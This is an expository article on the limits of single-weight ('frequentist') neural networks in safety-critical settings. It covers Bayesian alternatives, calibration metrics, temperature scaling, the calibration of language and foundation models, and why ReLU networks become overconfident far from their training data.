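# Limitations of the frequentist approach to deep learning in safety-critical applications

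## What does "frequentist" mean when said of a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training by fitting the function to examples. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are used to recognise objects in images, translate text and read medical scans, and nearly all of them have one fixed set of weights after training. Researchers who work on Bayesian neural networks, which instead keep a probability distribution over the weights, call this usual practice the frequentist approach to deep learning. They argue that it has faults that matter most in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can cause death, injury or serious damage.

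*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) summarises the complaint as miscalibrated confidence, failure on unfamiliar inputs, sensitivity to changed conditions, vulnerability to adversarial attack, poor interpretability and a weak understanding of generalisation. Whether a Bayesian treatment would fix any of these depends on what it changes about ordinary training.

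### One set of weights

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one score z per class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

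p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The formula converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three possible diagnoses into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the first diagnosis, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that answer, 67 per cent. The formula ensures that the outputs have the form of probabilities, but not that the network is right in 67 per cent of such cases.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels in the training data. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first diagnosis is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, calculates how the average loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats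 this many times, usually on small random batches of examples.

If w denotes all the network's weights and D the training data, the sum of the log probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels is log p(D|w), the log-likelihood of the weights. Minimising cross-entropy maximises this sum, so it is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. For a network that predicts a quantity instead of a class, minimising the squared error is also maximum likelihood estimation, provided the noise in the data is Gaussian.

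Many recipes also include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that discourages the network from fitting accidents of the training set. Here too there is a statistical reading. Suppose one believes, before seeing any data, that each weight is probably near zero, with a Gaussian distribution of variance σ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of that prior belief is −‖w‖²/2σ². Training with the matching amount of weight decay then maximises

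log p(D|w) + log p(w) = log p(D|w) − ‖w‖²/2σ² + constant

and the weights that maximise this sum are the maximum a posteriori estimate, the peak of the distribution that results from combining the prior with the data. A heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower prior, and no penalty at all to a flat one, which brings back maximum likelihood.

A network with weight decay has a prior, which is usually the mark of Bayesian statistics. Arbel and colleagues still do not call it Bayesian, because it predicts from a single setting of its weights and never averages over the alternatives. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes the standard procedure as choosing one value for each weight and discarding every other possible setting. It calls the result a point-estimate network.

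### Many sets of weights

A Bayesian neural network keeps the alternatives. It starts from Bayes' rule, applied to weights:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their say through the likelihood p(D|w). The denominator p(D) only makes the probabilities sum to one. To predict the label y of a new input x, the network takes an average over the posterior:

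p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Every possible set of weights contributes its own prediction, in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose that only two sets of weights fit a collection of training scans, and that they fit it equally well. For a new scan, one gives a tumour probability of 0.95 and the other 0.55. The Bayesian prediction is their average, 0.75. Ordinary training would end at one of the two sets, depending perhaps on its random starting point, and would output 0.95 or 0.55 without showing that the other answer had equal support. If both sets gave 0.95, the average would also be 0.95, so averaging can improve predictions only where weights that fit the data equally well disagree.

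Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of practical size, because it ranges over millions of dimensions and the posterior has many separate peaks. Practitioners use substitutes:

- The Laplace approximation trains a network in the ordinary way and then places a Gaussian distribution around the resulting weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss at that point.
- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts their means and variances until the result lies as close as possible to the posterior.
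- Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units at prediction time, repeats the prediction several times and averages the answers.
- Sampling methods, chiefly Markov chain Monte Carlo, move through the space of weights in random steps so designed that in the long run they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train separately, and its prediction is the average of theirs.

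Claims about how "Bayesian neural networks" behave in practice are therefore nearly always about one of these substitutes, and how well they perform has to be tested empirically because it can't be deduced from the formula.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The case for averaging rests on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of sensor noise. If a distance sensor's readings vary by a few centimetres, a million more readings will not reveal where in that range the next one will fall. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. If a network's training set holds thousands of chest X-rays from adults but only a handful from children, many sets of weights may agree on the adults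 and differ on the children. More scans of children would show which sets to keep.

Jospin and colleagues locate both kinds of uncertainty in the predictive average. Aleatoric uncertainty is in p(y|x,w), the spread of answers once the weights are fixed, and epistemic uncertainty is in p(w|D), the spread of the weights themselves. A point-estimate network represents only aleatoric uncertainty. It can learn to output 50 per cent for a type of blurred scan if the training data contained both outcomes for such scans. But it has no term for uncertainty about the weights, because reducing p(w|D) to a single point sets that uncertainty to zero. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at King's College London, argues that a single point estimate discards epistemic uncertainty entirely and that the overconfidence of modern networks confirms this limitation.

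The first half of that is true by construction, but the second half is a causal claim, and the formula doesn't show how much of the observed overconfidence the missing term explains. With few parameters and abundant data, the posterior would contract almost to a point, and averaging would hardly matter. Arbel and colleagues observe that neural networks are usually far from that condition because they have many more weights than training examples. Averaging could therefore make a difference, but this doesn't establish that it does.

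### A loose label

In this literature "frequentist" means little more than "not Bayesian", though statisticians mean much more by it. Huang applies the word to any network with a single deterministic value for each weight. Arbel and colleagues use "frequentist" and "classic" interchangeably for methods that treat parameters as fixed quantities, while Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, prefer "classical".

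*Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Melev and Kauermann, 2025) sets out the fuller sense. Frequentist statistics treats the parameters as fixed but unknown and the data as random, so the dataset at hand is one of many that could have been drawn. An estimator is a rule that turns datasets into estimates, and its uncertainty is how much those estimates vary from draw to draw. Frequentist guarantees apply to the rule. For example, the coverage of a procedure for confidence intervals is the share of repeated draws in which the interval contains the true value, and for 95 per cent intervals it must be at least 95 per cent. Bayesian statistics instead holds the data fixed and gives the parameters a distribution. This provides a coherent way to update beliefs but does not guarantee how often they will be correct.

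By this definition, ordinary network training is half of a frequentist analysis. It computes an estimate but not how that estimate would have varied with different data, and it supplies no interval or guarantee. Melev and Kauermann do not draw this conclusion, but they explain why the missing half is hard to provide. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which resamples the dataset, refits the model to each resample and records how much the results vary. For a modern network, each refit is another long training run, and there are often too few data for resampling to imitate fresh draws. The alternative is to derive the estimator's distribution mathematically, which is difficult for networks even with unlimited data and harder with a finite amount. It also assumes that the correct model lies within the class under study.

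Evaluating a neural network on a test set can properly be called frequentist. Engineers keep some examples out of training, and the network's error rate on them estimates the long-run frequency of errors on new inputs from the same source. Arbel and colleagues mean this when they describe performance on unseen data as the primary goal of the frequentist approach. But the error rate is an average over inputs, so a doctor with one scan and an output of 0.67 cannot tell from it whether that particular output is trustworthy.

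A posterior does not come with long-run guarantees either. Under the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, Bayesian and frequentist inference converge as the amount of data grows and the number of parameters stays fixed. The posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and Bayesian intervals acquire correct coverage. Melev and Kauermann point out that the theorem largely does not apply to modern networks, which have at least about as many parameters as examples. The prior continues to influence the posterior in these networks, and there is no clear guidance on how to choose it.

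They go further and deny that the posterior measures uncertainty at all. They note that Bayesian updating solves an optimisation problem by finding the distribution over models that keeps the expected loss low while staying close to the prior. In their view, this solution is a weighted ensemble of models, and its spread need not match the frequency of errors. They illustrated this with a simulated linear regression with 20 parameters and 30 observations. They drew the true parameters from a bell curve around zero and tried 21 priors with centres from −10 to 10. Averaged over ten runs, the 90 per cent Bayesian intervals contained less than 90 per cent of new observations for every prior, and only about half for the priors furthest from the truth.

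The simulation supports the narrow point that having a posterior does not guarantee coverage when data are scarce. It used a linear regression with deliberately bad priors, which is very different from a neural network, and a Bayesian could fairly reply that beliefs that conflict with the facts should produce bad intervals. Still, the point matters more for networks than for other models, because a single weight has no meaning by which to judge whether its prior is reasonable.

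The label also fits some methods poorly. Dropout began as a way to stop ordinary networks from overfitting, but it becomes approximate Bayesian inference when it stays on at prediction time. Deep ensembles were first presented as essentially non-Bayesian, and other researchers have since reinterpreted them as a rough sample from the posterior, although each member is a point estimate. Melev and Kauermann describe the contrast more clearly, distinguishing a point estimator, which takes a dataset and returns one function, from a random estimator, which returns a probability distribution over functions. "Point-estimate network" is therefore the more exact name for what the Bayesian literature calls a frequentist network.

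Taken literally, the usual label "frequentist" would make overconfident networks count as a failure of frequentist statistics, even though its central requirement is that stated probabilities hold up in repeated use. The label would also obscure the possibility of addressing overconfidence with frequentist tools such as conformal prediction, which adds coverage guarantees to a network after training.

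### Six faults and the cures claimed for them

Arbel and colleagues introduced their list of faults in 2023 by saying that deep learning, despite its use in research, had found only limited application where safety is critical. For each fault, they name a benefit that the Bayesian approach should bring. These benefits differ a good deal in kind and in how firmly they assert them.

They are most confident about calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated network is right in nine out of ten of the cases to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. Point-estimate networks are often accurate but miscalibrated, they write, and reading softmax outputs as probabilities has no sound statistical basis. The Bayesian paradigm, they say, "provides well-founded and well-calibrated uncertainty estimates" through consistent use of Bayes' rule,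 which is too strong as a general claim. Huang, who also turns to Bayesian methods for better calibration, notes that the benefit depends on a well-specified model. A poor prior, a wrong likelihood or a crude approximation to the posterior can each undermine that benefit.

One entry in the list covers both out-of-distribution inputs and domain shift. Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind absent from the training data, such as an object of an unknown class. Domain shift is a change in the conditions of use, such as a different hospital, camera or weather, while the task stays the same. Both break the assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. The hope is that plausible sets of weights will disagree far from the training data, making the averaged prediction gradually less confident as, for example, an image becomes more corrupted. The primer says only that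 the Bayesian paradigm "should again be beneficial" here. Any benefit would be a warning. A network that gives 55 per cent to a wrong answer instead of 99 has still made the mistake, but a supervising doctor or a fallback system can act on the lower confidence.

The argument is weaker for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err. An altered image can look identical to the original to a human eye. Arbel and colleagues suggest that, "intuitively", a network that quantifies its uncertainty has a natural protection, and that this makes Bayesian networks appealing where safety must be provably guaranteed. But an intuition cannot provide that guarantee. Later in the same primer, they report that Bayesian networks typically fall far short of the best defences against such attacks, and that studies of robustness to ordinary noise contradict one another.

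The benefits claimed for interpretability don't address the stated problem, which is that networks cannot explain their reasoning in a way people can understand. One claimed benefit is that choosing a prior makes the designer consider which tasks resemble the present one and how to model its noise. The other is that thinking about distributions over functions, instead of over weights, can lead to more interpretable architectures. These may be real advantages for someone who builds a model, but neither explains to a radiologist why the network flagged a particular scan.

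A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit, holding with a stated probability, on a network's error rate on new data from the same source as its training data. Traditional bounds for point-estimate networks are vacuous because they exceed 100 per cent. Developers therefore rely on held-out data, which in fields such as medicine means giving up examples they could have used for training. Arbel and colleagues credit the Bayesian paradigm with the tightest bounds available for deep networks, "in conjunction with a frequentist approach termed PAC-Bayes". PAC-Bayes limits the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution. That distribution is the Bayesian contribution, but the guarantee is frequentist in the strict sense because it holds over repeated draws of the training data.

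A later table by Sheinkman and Wade also gives Bayesian networks the advantage in interpretability, robustness to unfamiliar inputs, resistance to attack and avoiding overconfidence. In their experiments, however, one sampling method was so overconfident on unfamiliar inputs that its intervals almost never contained the true value. Arbel was also one of 25 signatories of a broader manifesto, *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024). It presents Bayesian deep learning as a promising way to meet neglected needs, including handling uncertainty, but acknowledges that obstacles remain.

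The list does not separate two questions about each of the six faults. One is whether the fault is real and whether networks from 2025 and 2026 still have it. Apart from a 1999 theoretical paper, the studies that Arbel and colleagues cite in the list date from 2016 to 2021, and architectures, training sets and training methods have all changed since.

The other question is whether the fault comes from using a single set of weights. It could also come from the architecture, the loss function or gaps in the training data, which a Bayesian network normally shares with a point-estimate network. If the training data contain no scans of children, averaging over many sets of weights may show that the answer for a child is uncertain, but it cannot supply the missing knowledge. A fair test compares one set of weights with an average over many, using the same architecture and data. If the averaged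 network makes the same errors, either the cause lies elsewhere or the approximation to the posterior was too crude to show the benefit. If the fault shrinks, the single set of weights probably contributed to it, though a correction to one network might have worked as well with less computation.

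## When a network reports 90 per cent confidence, how often is it right?

Poor calibration is the easiest of the six faults to measure, and the one Bayesian researchers most confidently promise to fix. An engineer takes labelled examples held back from training, groups the network's answers by confidence and counts how many in each group are right. Because the examples come from the same source as the training data, the test covers only familiar inputs. On inputs far from the training data, or under changed conditions, the same level of confidence may correspond to a quite different accuracy.

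### Measuring the gap

The usual summary of such counts is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions n_b in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a network classifies 100 held-out scans. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 right, which is 85 per cent. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70 and gets 26 right, which is 65 per cent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, an average gap of 8 percentage points. The network is too confident in both groups, but the formula would give the same figure if it were too cautious by the same amounts.

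The measured error depends on the choice of bins. If the network had got 34 of the 40 scans at 0.70 right, it would have been underconfident on that group and overconfident on the other, and the two bins would give an error of 0.12. With all 100 scans in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.85, and the error would be zero. Very small bins can inflate the error instead. A bin with five predictions at 0.90 can have an accuracy of 0.8 or 1.0 but never 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated network shows a gap there. This upward bias tends to be larger for less accurate networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that within one family of image classifiers, the more accurate networks looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse calibrated with another.

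A network can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident for one group of patients. Suppose it reports 0.95 confidence on each of 60 scans, 54 from adults and 6 from children. If it is right on all the adults' scans but only half of the children's, it is right on 57 out of 60, or 95 per cent. The calibration error is then zero, even though the network is right on only 50 per cent of the children's scans.

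A low calibration error does not guarantee that confidence is useful, either. The network in the first example was right on 77 of its 100 scans. If it had given every scan a confidence of 0.77, its calibration error would be zero, but a doctor could not use that number to choose which scans to check. Researchers therefore also report measures that depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The original network scores 0.175 and the constant one 0.177. Lower is better, so the original network does slightly better on this measure despite its overconfidence, because its confidence distinguishes harder scans from easier ones.

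Log loss, or cross-entropy, reverses the ranking. For the same right and wrong answers, it is 0.557 for the original network and 0.539 for the constant one. Nearly half of the original network's loss comes from the nine scans it got wrong at 95 per cent confidence. Such a heavy penalty may be appropriate where a confident error can kill someone. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best score in the long run. Neither separates calibration from accuracy, so they complement the calibration error but do not replace it.

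### Why training makes networks too sure

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising cross-entropy would yield the true probabilities. Softmax outputs therefore have a better statistical basis than Arbel and colleagues allow when they call reading them as probabilities unfounded. This also makes overconfidence puzzling, because ordinary training already minimises a measure that penalises it.

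But the training set is finite, and a large network can fit nearly all of it. When the scores are 2, 1 and 0, as before, and the first diagnosis is correct, the confidence is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling all three scores raises the confidence to 0.87 and cuts the loss to 0.14, and doubling them again gives 0.98 and 0.02. The predicted diagnosis stays the same. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss just by making its scores larger, and gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. If a new scan gets the same initial scores but the third diagnosis is correct, the two doublings raise the loss from 2.41 to 8.02.

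Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Late in training they reduced the size of the gradient steps, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. The log loss then rose again while the error rate kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. The network was overfitting its probabilities even as its classifications improved. A developer who cares only about accuracy would keep training through this period and end up with a more accurate classifier whose confidence was less reliable.

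Overfitting may not fully explain poor calibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) cite theoretical results on logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

The same 2017 paper made overconfidence a standard complaint about deep learning. Guo and colleagues cited work from 2005 in which neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way decisions, and asked what had changed. On CIFAR-100, the five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, had a calibration error of 4.9 per cent. A 110-layer residual network, a modern design with connections that skip layers, was more accurate but had an error of 16.5 per cent. When they varied the design, calibration worsened with greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers to make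 training easier) and lighter weight decay.

They did not claim to have shown causes, but the weight decay result bears directly on the Bayesian argument. Calibration kept improving as they increased the decay well beyond the point of best accuracy. Heavier decay corresponds to a narrower prior, so in effect a narrower prior improved the calibration of a network that never averaged over its weights.

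### Repairing confidence with one number

Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, leaves the trained weights alone. It divides every score by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

For scores of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged at 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 gives 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order of the classes is the same, so the network's answer and its accuracy don't change. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it.

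An engineer chooses T by running the network on held-out labelled examples and finding the value that minimises the log loss. This takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and document classifiers, using 15 bins to calculate the calibration error. A selection of their results shows how well it worked.

| Task | Network | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
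| Small photographs, 100 classes | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| News articles, 20 classes | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles, 8 classes | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

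More elaborate corrections did no better on the images. One fitted a whole matrix of numbers to the scores, but it had so many parameters that it overfitted the held-out examples and made the 110-layer network worse, with an error of 25.5 per cent. Another allowed a separate factor for each class. The fitted factors were almost equal, so most of the error in these networks' confidence was an error of scale shared by all the classes.

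Fitting a temperature by minimising the log loss can correct the miscalibration that minimising the same loss caused in training. Mattei and Loureiro give the classical explanation, which is that a single parameter fitted to fresh data has little room to overfit. At the best temperature, the average loss on the held-out examples equals the loss one would expect if the network's own probabilities were true. They also note that the method fails when the network makes no errors on the held-out set, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100 per cent. This could easily happen with a small medical dataset and an accurate network. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

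### A trend that did not continue

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become more overconfident as they became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues, at Google, tested this four years later on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones on ImageNet, before temperature scaling. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither relies on convolutions, the small filters that slide across an image in earlier networks. The ranking was largely the same under the Brier score and log loss, so it was not an artefact of binning.

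Within most families, the larger networks were slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling, which agrees with Guo and colleagues, but the differences between families were too large for size to explain. The amount of training data did not explain them either. One network had calibration errors of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images respectively. That left architecture as the most likely cause, although the paper offered only speculation about which architectural feature mattered.

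Better calibration did not always make up for lower accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks in a system that could pass uncertain cases to a person at a fixed cost. One network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had a calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate network cost less to use as long as the system passed on no more than 70 per cent of cases.

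Arbel and colleagues cite this study in their list of faults as evidence that point-estimate networks are miscalibrated. Its main finding was that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Each of these classifiers had one fixed set of weights, as did LeNet and the 110-layer network of 2017, so having fixed weights cannot by itself explain why some networks were well calibrated and others badly.

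### What a temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling never corrects a wrong answer, because it never changes which class comes first. In two-way decisions it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, though with three or more classes the order can sometimes change. A hospital that sends the least confident tenth of two-way decisions to a specialist will therefore send the same scans whether or not it has fitted a temperature. Fitting one does, however, let the hospital set a threshold such as 95 per cent and know roughly how many errors to expect above it.

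The method also assumes that the labels are correct. Dermatologists may disagree about whether a lesion in a photograph is malignant, and the usual practice is to keep the majority's verdict as the label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this practice affects calibration. Suppose that seven in ten experts would call each lesion in some group malignant. The majority label is then always "malignant", so the loss on this group falls as the network's confidence in that label rises towards 100 per cent, even though three in ten experts would disagree with it.

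In an artificial example with such a 70–30 group, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the error against labels drawn from the experts' actual range of opinion from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. The effect also appears with real annotators. For one network on small photographs that many people had labelled, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to all the votes gave 3.18. The evidence for medicine is weaker, because the two skin-lesion datasets in the paper used simulated disagreement.

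In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found a gap in the same direction for all nine combinations of network and dataset he tested. Fitting to majority labels worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for a language task in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and often disagreed. His further claim that the gap grows with network size is weak, because this is a small preprint and the network was right only 50 to 53 per cent of the time in four of the six language tests.

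In both papers, better labels fix the problem. When Tao and colleagues fitted the correction to the annotators' individual votes, one randomly chosen vote per example worked as well as the full distribution. The network still used a single set of weights. Disagreement between experts is aleatoric uncertainty, which a point-estimate network can represent. A Bayesian network trained on majority labels would have the same wrong target.

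### Foundation models

Many current systems start from a foundation model, a network trained on very large and varied data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. As the title of *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) suggests, overconfidence is not the only error to expect from these models. CLIP, a widely used example, compares an image with a short description of each class and gives each pair a similarity between −1 and 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, fed these raw similarities into a softmax and got nearly equal probabilities for all classes, even when the top answer was right.

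The underconfidence comes from leaving out the large scale factor that CLIP learns in training. Without it, the highest possible confidence with ten classes is 45 per cent, reached when the similarity is 1 for the right class and −1 for the other nine. Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, probably because the model is normally used with this factor. A temperature well below 1 would restore the scaling.

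According to *Beyond Overconfidence*, corrections after training significantly improve the calibration of current vision models on familiar images, but help much less under severe changes in conditions. They barely helped one architecture, the Swin Transformer, even on familiar images. So the common error of scale that Guo and colleagues found is not universal.

### Language models

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Its developers first train it with cross-entropy on a huge body of text, which gives a base model. They then make it helpful in conversation through post-training. This includes both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that people or an automatic judge give the model's answers higher scores.

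Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why this extends from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. The theory predicts calibration on familiar questions when one can tell from the model's internal state, before it writes anything, how its possible answers will be distributed. It applies only to training with cross-entropy, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule that out.

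Two papers broadly agree that a language model's calibration depends on how it was trained. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models whose training had ended with reinforcement learning and trained them further in two ways. Fine-tuning on correct example answers, with cross-entropy loss, reduced the average calibration error to 0.034. More reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly, to 0.135, and only because the models became more accurate. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base version was well calibrated on a single wording of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

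Post-training may have this effect because of how models are rewarded and evaluated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that the automatic judges in reinforcement learning often favour confident answers, right or wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to train a model to guess.

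*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration on a task with some bearing on safety, in which a model must decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items. The items come from seven existing tests, and roughly half are harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A temperature of 9 lowers a model's confidence in a two-way decision from 99.99 per cent to 74 per cent.

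The Llama model's average results also conceal a large difference between harmful and benign items. The model flagged 85 per cent of the benign items, nearly always with high confidence. Its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items, where flagging is right, and 0.730 on benign ones. No single temperature can suit both groups. Lowering the model's confidence towards its overall accuracy of 54 per cent makes it too low for the harmful items, since the model judged 92 per cent of those correctly, and still leaves it far too high for the benign ones.

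Good calibration did not ensure that a model's errors were among its low-confidence answers. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking. But when Hu set aside the least confident half of the answers, as if for human review, OLMo still got 25 per cent of the rest wrong. Gemma-2-9B, which had a higher calibration error, got 8 per cent wrong. Most of the models tested are small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the largest systems of 2026. The calibration of such systems can also be harder to correct. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for comparison, does not expose its token probabilities, so outside users cannot rescale them with a temperature.

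The model can instead state its confidence in words or numbers. In Hu's test, these statements were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, although the token probabilities were better at picking out errors. However, *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found calibration errors above 0.25 in most settings for those tuned to follow instructions or to reason in text.

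Medical images are a harder test for simple corrections. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) measured confidence by how far several sampled answers to the same question agreed. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers instead of one, reduced the calibration error of a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, from 0.224 to 0.104. For a version four times as large, the error fell from 0.214 to 0.108, and no other correction did clearly better. An average gap of 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large for a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer.

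### What is left for a posterior to fix

Miscalibration on familiar data is still common, especially in language models after post-training, but it is a weak argument for using a posterior over the weights. Networks with a single set of weights range from well calibrated to badly overconfident, and in many of the bad cases, fitting one number to held-out data removes most of the calibration error. This correction keeps the single set of weights, so it should not work so well if having a single set were the main cause.

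A Bayesian could object that temperature scaling corrects overconfidence without addressing its cause. Training picks one setting of the weights, with scores that have grown too large, when other settings fit the data about as well and would give more moderate answers. Averaging over these settings should give less extreme answers from the start without holding back examples for calibration, which matters where data are scarce, as with rare diseases. But checking that the averaged network is calibrated also requires held-out data, which reduces this advantage. The Bayesian approach is also harder to apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning, because Bayes' rule needs a likelihood and the reward scores used in that training are not obviously one.

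The better argument for a posterior is that it can separate individual inputs that the trained network scores identically. Two scans may get the same score even though the other plausible sets of weights agree about the first and disagree about the second. A fitted temperature lowers both confidences by the same amount, whereas averaging over the weights would lower only the second. The expected calibration error might not reflect this difference, because it pools all predictions with similar confidence, but a specialist with time to check only one scan would want to know which one the weights disagree about. Such disagreement should be greatest for inputs that the training data hardly cover.

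## What does a network report about inputs unlike its training data?

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier with three possible diagnoses is given a photograph of a carpet. The softmax function divides a total probability of one among the three diagnoses, leaving none for "none of these". The closest available output to "don't know" is one third for each diagnosis. Ordinary training does not teach the network to give that output for a carpet, because the loss covers only the training images, each of which has one of the three labels. The network learns to estimate p(y|x), the probability of each diagnosis given the image, but not p(x), how likely such an image was to occur.

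A developer can add a fourth class called "other", but then has to collect examples of it, and "other" includes carpets, X-rays, blank frames and diseases that nobody has yet described. Most researchers therefore keep the known classes and check whether the network's confidence, or some other number computed from the network, changes when an input belongs to none of them. (Domain shift is a different problem, since one of the three diagnoses is still right.)

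### Why confidence grows with distance

Many networks become almost certain of their predictions on inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero.

For any particular input, each unit is either off or on, and a unit that is on passes its value through unchanged. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its scores are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V for each class. A different pattern of on and off units gives a different V and a. Because a network has finitely many units, it has finitely many patterns, and these divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning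 that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the region.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later. With only finitely many regions to cross, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the kth row of V. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so confidence tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical in the last region, and it leaves out exceptional directions in which two classes tie for the lead. Neither restriction matters much for a normally trained network.

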